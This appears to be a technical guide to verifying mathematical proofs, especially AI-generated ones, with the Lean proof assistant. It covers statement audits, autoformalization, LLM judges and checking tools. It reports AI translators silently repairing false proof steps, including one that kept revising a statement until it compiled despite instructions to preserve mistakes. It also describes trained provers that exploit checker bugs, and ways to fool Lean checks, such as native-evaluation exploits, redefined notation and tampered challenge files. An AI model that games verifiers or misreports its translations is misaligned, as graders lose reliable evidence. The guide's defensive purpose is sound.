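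The history of problem 728 is more encouraging. Given positive numbers ε and C, the problem asks for whole numbers a, b and n, with a and b both larger than εn, such that a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)! and a + b is greater than n + C log n. As originally worded, it has a trivial solution for any ε below 1, namely b = n with any large enough a, because a!·n! always divides n!·a!. The intended version also requires a + b − n to be at most about log n. This rules out b = n for large n, because a would then be at most about log n and could not exceed εn.

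*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that the problem statement was vague, and that the first AI solution settled one reading of it without anyone being sure that Erdős had intended that reading. Forum participants then agreed on what he must have meant, and a user asked GPT-5.2 Pro to extend its argument to that version. The model succeeded, and the problem became the first that the Erdős community recognized as solved autonomously by AI with no earlier solution in the literature.

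A formal version can also be impossible to refute. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open problems, rejected a formal statement of Vaught's conjecture, which concerns how many countable models a logical theory can have. The problem's source had stated it in terms of infinite cardinal numbers, and that form follows trivially from the continuum hypothesis. Lean's axioms do not settle the continuum hypothesis, so nobody could disprove this version in Lean, even with a counterexample to the intended conjecture.

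### OpenAI's 722 papers

Around 45 percent of the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with some Lean code, according to Xena, although the count of 290 theorems with code would make it 40 percent. Paper 194 is one of the 38 or so whose code does not state the main theorem. It claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra open since 1960, for every dimension, residue field and characteristic. The main theorem in the Lean file is instead the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Xena calls an impressive achievement in its own right. Running the file therefore verifies the corollary but not the conjecture. A post by theHigherGeometer (2026) suggests that the same is true of the paper on the homotopy hypothesis, a proposed correspondence between spaces and higher-dimensional algebraic structures.

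Xena's impression is that OpenAI published what it had while some formalizations were incomplete. OpenAI also documented the scope of individual formalizations, and a grader should read these notes first. For example, Qiu and colleagues point to a paper about a hyperbolic group. The paper's theorem requires a two-dimensional simplicial complex (a shape built from points, edges and triangles), but the Lean version omits the restriction to two dimensions, as OpenAI discloses in its notes.

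According to Xena, there is no reason to expect the other formalizations to be wrong, but for many of them nobody has yet systematically compared the statement with the paper. They are still worth having, because a sign error has already led to the retraction of three papers that came without Lean code.

### The classification of finite simple groups

In the opposite case, the code does aim at the main theorem, but few people can tell whether it succeeds. An example is the classification of finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups. By this theorem, each finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups. Axiom has announced a formal proof, using the statement in Tau Ceti.

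The statement is five lines long. Its file imports over 250,000 lines of Tau Ceti from more than 900 files, but the statement's meaning depends only on the roughly 5,600 lines that define the groups on the list. Most of the sporadic groups are not in Mathlib, so Mathlib's human reviewers have not vetted their definitions.

Xena describes the existence of the proof as by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If the code defined the wrong group in place of a sporadic one, the real group would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and no proof would compile. But this reasoning works only for mistakes that make the list too short. If a definition admitted groups that do not belong, the theorem would be weaker and easier to prove, and the proof would still compile. At the extreme, a definition that every simple group satisfied would make the classification trivial.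 A reviewer with limited time should therefore look first for definitions that admit too much.

### How to audit a statement

To begin an audit, the grader copies the statement into a separate file with a placeholder for the proof and only the imports and definitions it needs. This makes redefined notation and stray variables easier to see. The grader can then use the file as the fixed target required by comparator, the Lean developers' checking tool.

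The best target is a formal statement that other people wrote before the proof existed. *Formal Conjectures* already had statements of the Jacobian conjecture and the Hopf problem when AI-assisted solutions appeared in 2026, and formal proofs against those statements confirmed both results. OpenAI's formalization of its Navier–Stokes result also uses the project's statement, changing only imports, labels and notation. An ordinary theorem in a new preprint seldom has such a target. In the forum discussion that Rute started, Timothy Chow argued that an average referee would find it very hard to make sure the Lean version of such a theorem matches the original, even with a cooperative author.

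Next, the grader traces every definition that the statement uses, then every definition that those use, until only Mathlib's remain. This usually leaves a manageable amount to read. In the real projects that Qiu and colleagues collected, the median statement involved ten declarations from outside the standard libraries, although two involved more than 4,700. Tools can shorten the list. One reduced the 227 declarations behind the main theorem of a Brownian motion project to 14 that a person should read.

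Using a definition is a more reliable check than reading it, so the grader should also prove sanity lemmas, which are simple facts that must hold if the definition is right. For example, a new definition of the density of a set of whole numbers should let the grader prove that the even numbers have density one half. More than a third of the statements in *Formal Conjectures* are tests or basic facts of this kind. The grader should particularly check small and degenerate cases, such as zero, one, the empty set and the zero polynomial. One of the *Annals* theorems fails for polynomials in no variables, a case that the paper allows.

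The grader can then test the statement by having an automated prover or an AI model try to prove its negation and to derive a contradiction from its assumptions. DeepMind's AlphaProof regularly tries to prove and disprove the statements in *Formal Conjectures*, and most of the proofs and disproofs it finds turn out to result from errors in the formalization. A very short proof of a famous open problem is as suspicious as a disproof.

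*ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds a test that removes one assumption at a time. Its example is a function that moves a whole number x into the interval from lo to hi. One theorem states that the result never exceeds hi, assuming lo ≤ hi. The theorem needs this assumption, because without it random testing finds the counterexample lo = 1, hi = 0, x = 1. A second theorem states, under the same assumption, that the result is never below lo. Its proof works without the assumption, and the informal version never mentioned it, so the reviewer rejects the formal statement as too narrow.

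Che and colleagues ran such tests on 1,527 statements that people had labeled as faithful or unfaithful. The tests found a counterexample or contradiction for 47 statements, and people had labeled all but two of these unfaithful. Those two were false at n = 0, so their labels may be wrong. But the tests caught only 5 to 8 percent of the unfaithful statements. Most of the rest were true and consistent but didn't say what was meant, which no test of the statement alone can detect.

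A stronger safeguard is to have two people formalize the theorem independently and then prove in Lean that their versions are equivalent. If they made different mistakes, the attempt will usually fail and show where the versions differ. However, any two true statements are logically equivalent, so once both versions have been proved, Lean will accept the equivalence even if the statements are unrelated. The two people should therefore prove the equivalence before anyone proves the theorem, or prove that their definitions match one by one. Neither method will catch a mistake if both people misread the paper in the same way.

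An audit can also go out of date. In one change to Mathlib, an edit to a line above a definition changed the definition's meaning but not its text. This affected 26 theorems that used the definition, and a line-by-line comparison showed no difference in any of them. The tool ProofPatch records each reviewer's decision with a fingerprint of the statement and its definitions after Lean has expanded them. Che and colleagues tested it on 229 real revisions of Mathlib files, with 12,898 simulated decisions. It sent 118 decisions back for review, including 78 that a comparison of the statements' text would have missed.

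### What language models catch and miss

Few people have the expertise to read formal statements, so many projects use a language model to check whether the formal and informal versions match. Early checks of this kind accepted far too many translations. Ospanov and colleagues found that an automated judge approved about 97 percent of one system's translations of miniF2F problems, while human reviewers approved about 66 percent.

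Newer models do better, but not well enough to replace a human reader. Qiu and colleagues tested six models on 197 statements from real Lean projects, 110 of them unfaithful. The best, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged 83 percent of the statements correctly and caught 81 percent of the unfaithful ones. With a prompt that asked for a structured comparison, it caught 93 percent but raised more false alarms. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, proposed the reference labels used to calculate these figures, and a human judged only the cases where it was unsure. Errors that both models overlook would therefore not show up in the figures.

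Difficulty also affects how well models judge statements. In the tests by Che and colleagues, an open-weight model judged 85 percent of all statements correctly. But of the 78 graduate-level statements it flagged as unfaithful, only 40, about half, were. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that models are better at noticing a missing condition or a mismatched definition than at judging whether the logic of a translation preserves the meaning.

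A correct verdict can also rest on a wrong reason. In one case from *LeanReviewBench*, a paper requires a finite integral domain, a number system with subtraction, but the Lean version also allows systems without subtraction. GPT-6.1 Sol correctly rejected the statement, but for a different reason. Its explanation treated the real mismatch as harmless because every system the Lean version allows can supposedly be made into a field. This is false for the two-element system in which addition means "or" and multiplication means "and", since 1 + x is always 1 and so no element can be added to 1 to give 0. A grader who relied on the explanation would have repaired the wrong part of the statement.

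Some newer methods therefore compare the informal and formal versions part by part. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) links each piece of the informal text to the Lean code that expresses it and judges each link separately. *Fyan* (2026) also extracts and matches the parts of both versions. It costs about 20 times as much per statement as asking the same model a single question, though still only about 0.15 yuan, or a few US cents.

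Models are most useful when they can run Lean and have to produce evidence. Browning and colleagues gave each paper and its formal statement to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and asked the models to test special cases and look for an unexpectedly simple proof or disproof. Humans then reviewed the models' reports, and the team found the 11 mistakes its own experts had missed. By October 2026, nobody had reported another mistake in the published set.

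## Grading a proof written in ordinary language by translating it

By Xena's count, more than half of OpenAI's 722 papers came without Lean code. To check such a paper formally, a grader has to produce the code, usually by autoformalization, in which an AI system translates the prose into a proof assistant's language. The translated statement needs the same audit as any other. Translating the proof adds another problem, because the formal proof may be correct even if the written one is not.

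### Translating a proof claim by claim

Here is a flawed proof that n² − 1 is divisible by 8 whenever n is odd:

> n² − 1 = (n − 1)(n + 1). Since n is odd, both factors are even. Each factor is therefore divisible by 4, so the product is divisible by 8.

The theorem is true, but the claim about 4 is false. When n = 3, the factors are 2 and 4.

The grader first writes the formal statement, audits it and locks it, so that the translator cannot swap it for an easier one. The next job is to break the prose into separate claims and state each as a lemma, with a placeholder for its proof:

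```
theorem target (n : ℤ) (hn : Odd n) : 8 ∣ n ^ 2 - 1 := by sorry

theorem step1 (n : ℤ) : n ^ 2 - 1 = (n - 1) * (n + 1) := by sorry
theorem step2 (n : ℤ) (hn : Odd n) : Even (n - 1) ∧ Even (n + 1) := by sorry
theorem step3 (n : ℤ) (hn : Odd n) : 4 ∣ n - 1 ∧ 4 ∣ n + 1 := by sorry
```

An AI prover then works on one lemma at a time. It can prove `step1` and `step2` and derive `target` from `step1` and `step3`. It cannot prove `step3`, but it can disprove it with the counterexample n = 3. Each lemma corresponds to one claim in the prose, so the grader knows which claim failed.

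If the grader had asked only for a proof of `target`, the prover would have found a correct one, since one of any two consecutive even numbers is divisible by 4. The file would have compiled without revealing the mistake.

Pipelines for longer texts follow the same order. *LeanFlow* (Milikić, Guilloud and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that turns a document into a blueprint, which links each planned Lean declaration to its source passage and to the declarations it depends on. An AI reviewer approves each draft statement or sends it back. The pipeline then locks the statements and proves them one by one. Armstrong's agents also freeze the key propositions and lemmas along with the main theorem. Cheap models write most of the code and get about 80 percent of it right, and stronger models correct the rest.

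The checklist in *AIProver* (2026) requires the main formal proof to use each lemma where the original does, not just include it. The proof must also keep the same case splits, key constructions and overall method, so a proof by induction must remain a proof by induction. Lean's automation may finish a step that the prose treats as routine, but it may not replace the whole argument, for example by citing a Mathlib lemma that is already the theorem. *ProofFlow* (2025) turns similar requirements into a score that combines whether the Lean code compiles, whether each step keeps its meaning, and whether each step depends on the same earlier steps. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026), on formalizing proofs from Euclid's *Elements*, notes that the field still lacks a precise, checkable definition of a faithful proof.

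Locating a failed step is easier than explaining what is wrong with it. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks undergraduates' linear algebra proofs in Lean and turns Lean's error messages back into ordinary language. Experts judged that only 61 of 97 messages about individual steps identified the mistake as a human would. The others mostly concerned details much finer than anything the student had written. A grader should therefore use Lean to find the failed step and read the student's proof to work out what is wrong with it.

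### How far translation has come

Hales dates practical autoformalization to 2026. In September 2025, Math, Inc. formalized the prime number theorem, which describes how the primes thin out, but people had to step in whenever its AI got stuck. The formal statement was easy to audit because it used only one definition from outside Mathlib (Rute, 2025, *Checking large AI generated projects*).

In January 2026 Josef Urban reported that 130,000 lines of formal topology, covering large parts of a standard textbook, had been produced in two weeks in a proof assistant based on set theory. In March, Math, Inc. announced a formal proof that the best-known packing of spheres in 24 dimensions is the densest possible. As mentioned earlier, this proof shrank from about 500,000 lines to 200,000. In May a group at Meta formalized a large part of 26 mathematics textbooks in a project called ATLAS. A formal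 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem followed in September.

By then individual mathematicians could do such work with $200 AI subscriptions. Armstrong and collaborators also formalized a new preprint on the forced fluid-flow equations for which OpenAI had constructed a solution that blows up. The preprint shows that the construction cannot be improved to use an analytic forcing term, a particularly well-behaved kind. The formalization took one to two days and ran to 87,000 lines, so a grader can now hope to check a new research paper within days.

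These are reports of successes, and they don't tell a grader how often translation fails.

### How mathematicians check their own papers

Mathematicians were using proof assistants to settle doubts about their own work before AI could translate proofs into formal language. Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, gives the example of the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which Peter Scholze proposed in December 2020 to find out whether a proof was correct. A large team led by Johan Commelin finished it in July 2022.

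Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, describes how much less effort this translation now takes. Taylor took a Lean course in the fall of 2025 and, by Taylor's own account, was probably the worst student in it. About ten hours of class were still enough for Taylor to check later that research papers had been formalized correctly. In February 2026 a collaborator suggested having language models write the code, and within a month they had formalized two joint papers in Lean. More than a dozen colleagues have since done the same.

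The workflow depends on reading Lean, which is much quicker to learn than writing it. The author checks that the formal theorem matches the one in the paper and leaves the proof to an AI agent. To practice reading Lean, Taylor's group had a language model translate a theorem in two ways, one with a subtle error, and tried to identify the faulty version. Liehr and colleagues recommend this game in their guide.

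Taylor uses two versions of the workflow. The AI works with little human input when the aim is just to check quickly whether a theorem is correct, and a person guides the definitions and statements when the aim is to explore the structure of a proof or a field. Taylor also formalizes papers in stages. A paper of over 100 pages on differential equations typically has five or six nearly independent parts that must fit together at the end. Once Lean has verified one part, the authors can take more risks with the next.

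Unlike an outside grader, an author knows what the text was supposed to mean. *PaperFormalizer* (Blanchet, 2026) presents a pipeline that uses this knowledge. It stops to ask the author whenever a statement has more than one reading, and it proposes every repair for the author to accept or decline. It then produces a revised paper and a report of the changes. An outside grader should also require such a report, because every repair to the mathematics corrects a fault in the submitted text.

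### What a pass says about the written proof

Without such a report, the grader may never learn of a repair. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) call this silent correction in *FaithformBench*, and they tested eight translators for it. They took 12,784 reasoning steps from solutions that human experts had marked error-free, and had a language model change each step slightly to make it false. They then translated both versions into Lean and tried to prove or refute each translation. If the translation of a false step can be proved, the translator must have changed the step's meaning.

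In one example, a step started from the equation 3ˣ = 5, and changing 45 to 51 made the step false. The translator had correctly made x a real number in the original step, but it made x a natural number in the false one. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the translation of the false step was vacuously true.

All four translators specially trained for the task often silently corrected mistakes. On the three harder sets of problems, the translator that did best with correct steps also repaired the most false ones. Cornish and colleagues suspect that training rewards provable statements, and a repaired statement is easier to prove than a faithful translation of a mistake. General-purpose models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro repaired far fewer false steps.

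Guo and colleagues found the same pattern in real student work. Their system mistranslated 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. Often a student had made a small slip, such as leaving out a transpose so that the sizes of two matrices no longer matched. The faithful Lean statement would not compile, and although the system had been instructed to preserve mistakes, it kept revising the statement until it compiled, which removed the slip.

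If the translation repairs an error in the proof, someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can welcome the repair, since the kernel has checked a complete proof. But for an exam, or for a paper whose argument other people will reuse, it is wrong to pass the flawed original. A grader can measure this risk by planting a few known errors in correct proofs and counting how many the pipeline passes.

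### Why a failed translation is weak evidence of an error

A failure may come from the translator rather than the proof. *LeanMarathon* (2026) formalized two recent research papers whose proofs AI had helped to discover, after another AI system, Aristotle, had failed on both after tens of hours. Older translators were far weaker. In *LeanTutor* (2025), a baseline model correctly translated only about a third of individual proof steps and about 7 percent of correct proofs in full.

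A translation can also fail because of gaps in the library. *AutoformBench* gave AI agents the written proofs for 341 theorems. Different models tended to struggle with the same tasks, and success depended less on the field of mathematics than on whether a model could build the definitions and lemmas that Mathlib lacked. Unstated conventions cause failures too. Some students in the study by Guo and colleagues did not give the dimensions of their matrices, and the system treated the matrices as ordinary numbers.

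Stronger evidence of an error is a formal proof that a faithfully translated step is false, as with `step3` above. A lemma that stays unproved after everything around it has been proved is also worth a human's attention. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) is a first-person account of such a case. Its author had written a disputed 60-page proof that certain objects do not exist, and a reviewer advised formalizing it in Lean. The formalization allowed only the three standard axioms. Lean accepted the reductions and whole families of cases, but the argument still needed one hypothesis that the original proof had never established. The gap produced no error message and appeared only as an extra assumption in the final theorem, so the result is now conditional on that hypothesis.

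### Error rates of formal and informal graders

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *FaithSieve*. They had GPT-4o write 550 proofs, and doctoral students in mathematics marked each as correct or located its first error. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that several newer ones have since overtaken, then graded the proofs in two ways. In the first, it read the prose and gave a verdict. In the second, it worked inside a pipeline that split the proof into small steps, picked out suspicious ones and tried to prove or refute most of these in Lean.

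| Proofs | Grader | Wrong proofs passed | Correct proofs failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad | Model alone | 8 of 197 (4.1%) | 33 of 153 (21.6%) |
| Olympiad | Model with Lean | 8 of 197 (4.1%) | 14 of 153 (9.2%) |
| University | Model alone | 4 of 70 (5.7%) | 22 of 130 (16.9%) |
| University | Model with Lean | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 9 of 130 (6.9%) |

The pipeline more than halved the false fails but did not reduce the false passes. This is probably because a Lean proof can clear a step the model wrongly doubted, but an error in a step the model never doubted does not reach Lean. On the olympiad problems, the pipeline selected only about a third of the steps for closer checking.

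Lean helped only when the translations were faithful. An AI filter rejected statements that seemed not to match the prose. When Wang and colleagues loosened it, the share of correct verdicts on the olympiad proofs fell from 93.7 to 86.3 percent, below the 88.3 percent for the model that only read the prose. Even the full filter accepted 13 of the 20 unfaithful statements found in a human audit of 135. Removing the fine splitting of proofs caused a larger drop in accuracy, to 72.3 percent.

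False fails were also the main problem in the classroom study by Guo and colleagues. Of 56 student proofs that experts considered fully correct, the system marked 11 as wrong and 4 as incomplete, a false-fail rate of 27 percent. It used fast models and a library of lemmas built around the expected solutions, so unusual approaches often failed. False passes were rare. In one case, the system treated a wrong step as a repetition of something already known and never checked it.

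Neither experiment compared complete translations of research papers with the verdicts of expert referees. The closest comparison is in *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026), which reports on a competition that accepted both prose and Lean proofs. For one of its conjectures, evaluators examined four Lean submissions. One was a complete proof, one proved only partial results, and two had major problems and did not state the right theorem. After consulting the problem's author, the evaluators could say only that several prose proofs were probably correct.

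### When translation is worth the cost

Wang and colleagues' pipeline used about 125,000 tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) per problem, 137 times as many as a single reading. Repeating the reading did not help. On the university proofs, combining five verdicts gave 85.5 percent accuracy, slightly less than one verdict gave. In a test on other reasoning problems with a small model, 241 votes took as much computation as the pipeline and reached 53 percent accuracy, while the pipeline reached 74.5 percent.

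Translating a whole paper takes more work, but the case for it is strong when most submissions are wrong. *LeanMarathon* cites a Google DeepMind search for solutions to Erdős problems, in which only 6.5 percent of 200 graded candidates were meaningfully correct. Suppose a model with the error rates in the first row of the table graded 1,000 proofs of that quality. It would pass about 51 of the 65 correct proofs and 38 of the 935 wrong ones, so more than two in five passes would be mistaken. The error rates for research proofs may differ, but even a fairly accurate judge produces many false passes when correct proofs are this rare. With a complete translation and an audited statement, a wrong proof would pass only if its theorem was true anyway.

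Translation is a poor choice when the proof relies on a large theory that Mathlib lacks and the grader is unwilling to assume the missing results. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) offers a substitute that borrows the structure of a formal proof but stays in ordinary language. A model rewrites the proof as short modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, and then checks them one at a time. On 16 AI-written research proofs that referees had already examined, one run found 66 percent of the known errors, compared with 54 percent for a model reading the whole proof, with no larger a share of false alarms. But the method gives no guarantee. In 100 papers whose authors later corrected mistakes, it missed about 40 percent of the known errors even after eight runs.

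## Building a checking pipeline for Lean submissions

Once a grader has an audited statement and Lean code offered as its proof, the last step is to run the checks. The choice of checks depends on whether the grader treats the submission as honest or possibly malicious.

Lean's manual calls code "honest" if it is meant to produce a valid proof. Such code may contain mistakes and buggy tactics, but nothing that serves only to get around the system. Malicious code is designed to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the machine, and the manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in this class. That may seem harsh, since Breitner, a Lean developer, reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) never having seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone had asked it to.

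But an AI system can produce a false pass without any plan to deceive. As Rute explains in *A better Lean checker* (2025), a model trained by trial and error makes millions of attempts, may hit on a bug by chance, and then learns to repeat whatever worked. A grader can seldom tell from the code whether this has happened. Treating every AI submission as malicious takes some setup and computing time, but the grader no longer has to guess. The manual now recommends always using comparator, its strongest check, if a proof might be malicious. The May 2026 version did not include this advice.

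### Four checks of increasing strength

The manual describes a clean compile, a list of the axioms used, a recheck of the stored proofs with a tool named lean4checker, and comparator. Each catches some false passes that the weaker ones miss:

| Kind of false pass | What the grader sees | Weakest check that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder in an imported result | `sorryAx` among the axioms | Axiom list |
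| Added axiom | An unfamiliar name among the axioms | Axiom list |
| Native evaluation | An axiom with `_native` in its name | Axiom list |
| Theorem stored without a kernel check | Nothing unusual until the recheck rejects it | lean4checker |
| Theorem missing from the stored file | Nothing unusual until a tool looks for it by name | comparator |
| Changed notation or statement | A mismatch with the trusted statement | comparator |

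A clean compile means Lean builds the file without errors or warnings, which gives the same assurance as the blue double check mark in the editor. It rules out an unfinished proof, a placeholder in the theorem itself, and accidental damage from a buggy tactic. This is enough for everyday work with code from trusted colleagues.

Even compiling an untrusted file is risky, because Lean runs any program the file contains. Participants in the discussion Rute started point out that such a program could infect the machine with a virus or alter the Lean installation so that it always accepts certain proofs. A grader should therefore build submissions only in a sandbox, which restricts what a program can read and change on the machine.

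The axiom list from `#print axioms` shows added axioms and placeholders hidden in imported results. It also shows native evaluation, which is harder to judge because it has legitimate uses. For example, the tactic `bv_decide` relies on it, and Lean's manual describes such specific uses as generally trustworthy. Native evaluation is risky because the compiled code may give a different answer from the definition the kernel uses.

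*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, reports that on an extreme input, one of Lean's string functions returned an empty string by its definition but a non-empty one when compiled. The company's researchers used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem, and the editor showed blue check marks beside the result. The kernel had no bug, and the only visible symptom was a fourth entry in the axiom list, after the three standard axioms. The string function's bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers fixed it within five days.

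Since version 4.29, Lean has added a separate axiom for each native computation. Older versions show a single axiom, `Lean.trustCompiler`, however many computations the proof contains. The simplest policy for AI submissions is to reject native evaluation unless the task needs it.

A clean axiom list is not conclusive, because the command runs in the same Lean session as the submission, and a metaprogram can change what it prints. The function behind the command has also had bugs. A participant in *Checking axioms with leanchecker* (2025), a discussion that Wieser started, mentions a case where the function returned an empty list for a theorem that contained a placeholder.

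The next check, lean4checker, reruns the kernel on the finished declarations and proofs that Lean has stored in files. This catches theorems that a metaprogram stored without a kernel check, as well as bugs in Lean's bookkeeping, for example when Lean processes several proofs at once. The `--fresh` option matters because without it the user can tell the tool to skip some files and assume they are correct.

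But lean4checker does not validate the format of the stored files, so an attacker could craft a corrupt one. It also has no record of which theorem the grader wanted, so if a bug prevents Lean from storing that theorem, lean4checker finds no errors in the rest and reports success.

Changed notation gets past lean4checker too. Rute gives a two-line example that redefines addition of natural numbers as multiplication, which makes "1 + 0 = 0" provable. The theorem passes the build, the axiom check and lean4checker, and Lean still displays it as "1 + 0 = 0". A tool can detect this automatically only by comparing the theorem with a version that the submitter could not influence.

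### How comparator works

Comparator, from the Lean FRO, makes that comparison. The grader writes a challenge file that states the theorem, with a placeholder for the proof. The submitter supplies a solution file containing the same theorem with a real proof. The design trusts the challenge file but allows the solution to be "arbitrarily evil", as Henrik Böving, who developed the tool, explains in *FRO's new verifier* (2025), a discussion Rute started.

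Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool's page in Lean's package index, sets out the steps:

1. Comparator builds the challenge file in a sandbox and exports it, which means writing its contents out in a simple format that other programs can read.
2. It builds the solution file in a sandbox. Programs in the submission can read the machine's files but can write almost nowhere except the project's build directory.
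3. It exports the solution, again in a sandbox.
4. It compares the two exports. Every definition that the challenge's statement uses, directly or through other definitions, must be identical in the solution.
5. It checks that the proof uses only the axioms that the grader has permitted.
6. It replays the exported solution through the kernel, outside the sandbox.

The export is needed even though Lean has already stored the proof on disk, because the stored files contain memory addresses that Lean follows without checking. A crafted file could therefore take control of any program that opens it. Comparator never opens the files itself. A separate program does the export, and if a crafted file takes control of that program, the most it can do is send comparator bad data, which comparator checks like any other submission. The replay can safely run outside the sandbox because by then only proof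 terms remain and none of the submission's programs run.

By Böving's count, the core logic, which compares statements, checks axioms and calls the kernel, is 176 lines of code. Building and exporting take most of the running time.

### A small example

The theorem `pqp` from the beginning needs only a few short files. The challenge and solution are:

```
-- Challenge.lean
theorem pqp (P Q : Prop) (hP : P) (hQ : Q) : P ∧ Q ∧ P := sorry

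-- Solution.lean
theorem pqp (P Q : Prop) (hP : P) (hQ : Q) : P ∧ Q ∧ P :=
  ⟨hP, hQ, hP⟩
```

The configuration file tells comparator what to check:

```
{
    "challenge_module": "Challenge",
    "solution_module": "Solution",
    "theorem_names": ["pqp"],
    "permitted_axioms": ["propext", "Quot.sound", "Classical.choice"],
    "enable_nanoda": true
}
```

The first two entries name the files. `theorem_names` lists the theorems to grade, and the guarantee covers only these. `permitted_axioms` contains the three standard axioms. Placeholders and native evaluation count as axioms, so leaving them off the list bans them. The last entry adds nanoda, an external checker written independently of Lean's kernel.

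If the solution proved only "P and Q" under the name `pqp`, the statements would differ and comparator would reject the solution in step 4. A placeholder would fail in step 5, and a theorem stored without a valid proof would fail in step 6.

A project also needs a file named `lakefile.toml`, which tells Lean's build tool, Lake, that both files exist. In a discussion that Rute started, *Does anyone use Comparator?* (2025), one user got an "unknown target" error while setting this up, then another error from mismatched versions. The exporter has to match the project's version of Lean. Setup is simpler now that Lake has its own command, `lake comparator`. For possibly malicious submissions, Lean's manual says to add the `--paranoid` option, which checks the proof with several independently written kernels.

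When a task asks for an answer as well as a proof, the challenge leaves a definition open, and the grader lists its name under `definition_names`. Comparator checks that the submitted definition has the right name and type and uses only permitted axioms. As with the answer blanks in *Formal Conjectures*, a person still has to judge whether the definition answers the question or just restates it.

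### Keeping the challenge file trustworthy

Comparator's guarantee assumes that nobody has already compiled the solution, or other untrusted code, on the same machine. Otherwise, that code may have rewritten the challenge file to contain an easier theorem. This requirement surprised Alexeev, who often works on a solution for a long time and compiles it repeatedly. Rute replied that the author can compile it as often as necessary, as long as the challenge file is stored somewhere safe, such as an online repository. For the strictest check, the grader combines the challenge and solution files on a fresh machine. In December 2025, Rute considered the attack beyond the ability of current AI and almost all Lean users. That may have changed, and using a fresh copy on a clean machine takes little effort.

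The grader must also prevent submitters from changing the other files that control the check. The LeanEval benchmark does this by separating the participant's files from the organizers' in each problem's folder. According to Reservoir's *lean eval*, participants write their proofs in `Submission.lean` and a folder of helper files, and leave the challenge, the configuration and `lakefile.toml` unchanged. `Solution.lean`, which connects the participant's theorem to the challenge, also belongs to the organizers.

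Everything that the challenge file imports must be trustworthy too. This usually means Mathlib, which most people download as prebuilt files. Reservoir permits this if the grader trusts that nobody has modified them. For example, in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) confirmed that all 8,322 Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones.

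Submissions often arrive with no earlier formal statement to serve as the challenge. Böving warns that extracting one automatically from the submission is an easy trap, because the whole check depends on the challenge being right. Rute suggests restating the theorem independently and then using the submitted result to prove the new version. This proof should fail if the submitted theorem is weaker or different. When restating the theorem is impractical, extracting a challenge from the submission at least gives a person a short file to audit.

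The comparison step can reject a valid proof. Comparator compares the statements symbol by symbol after Lean has expanded them, so two versions that mean the same can fail to match. Thomas Zhu, who worked on the AI prover Seed-Prover, reports that even a looser comparison rejected a few valid proofs. In some of these, a standard line at the top of the file had changed how Lean interpreted the statement. The team had to inspect these cases by hand.

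### SafeVerify and Axiom's verify_proof

Two other tools compare a submission with a trusted statement, but each assumes more about the submission than comparator does.

SafeVerify is older than comparator. According to Reservoir's *SafeVerify*, the grader first compiles the target and the submission, then gives the tool the stored results. SafeVerify replays the submission through the kernel, checks that its theorems match the target's names and types, and permits only the three standard axioms. It doesn't replay imported files unless the grader modifies the tool, so it suits submissions that consist of one file on top of a trusted library. It also doesn't isolate the compilation, so the grader has to provide a sandbox.

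SafeVerify does not check for keywords such as `implemented_by` and `extern`, which make Lean run different code from the code that the theorem describes. This matters little for pure mathematics, but if the submission is a program with a proof that it works, the program that runs may not be the one the proof is about. The tool's documentation suggests searching the source text for these keywords and banning them.

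SafeVerify also has a less obvious gap in how it treats definitions. If the target file contains a finished function that calls an unfinished one, the tool counts both as unfinished, and the submission may change the body of either. To keep the finished function fixed, a grader has to write the target differently.

SafeVerify's main advantage today is that it has versions for old releases of Lean. Anyone rechecking the published proofs from DeepSeek Prover V2 or Seed Prover, two AI systems from 2025, can use those versions instead of updating thousands of lines of code.

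Axiom Math's *verify_proof* documents a web service for checking Lean proofs. By default the service ignores the submission's imports and uses a ready-built environment instead, which makes it fast. A sample response in the documentation took 160 milliseconds. It can also check whether a submission proves the negation of the statement, which is useful if the grader doesn't know whether the statement is true.

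The service is this fast because it relies on the Lean environment to behave correctly. Axiom acknowledges that a "sufficiently creative adversary" could use metaprogramming to make an invalid proof look valid, and does not expect to fix this. For untrusted code, it recommends tools that run proofs in isolation. Some of the service's options also weaken the check. For example, if the grader lets a helper lemma contain a placeholder, the service also ignores disallowed axioms in that lemma. If the grader permits native evaluation by matching a pattern in axiom names, an attacker can add a false axiom whose name fits the pattern.

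A pipeline can sensibly use `verify_proof` to filter large numbers of attempts quickly and comparator to check any result that someone will rely on. Treating Mathlib's theorems as axioms instead of replaying their proofs would make comparator faster, but Böving does not want the official tool to offer this because people would then have to ask which version of the check a proof had passed.

### Rechecking a whole project with `lake check`

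In October 2026, Lean 4.35 introduced `lake check`, which does the same job as lean4checker for a whole project, but more safely. De Moura explains that the command exports the project and rechecks it in a sandbox, using a stripped-down version of the official kernel. The `--inadvisably-no-sandbox` option turns the sandbox off.

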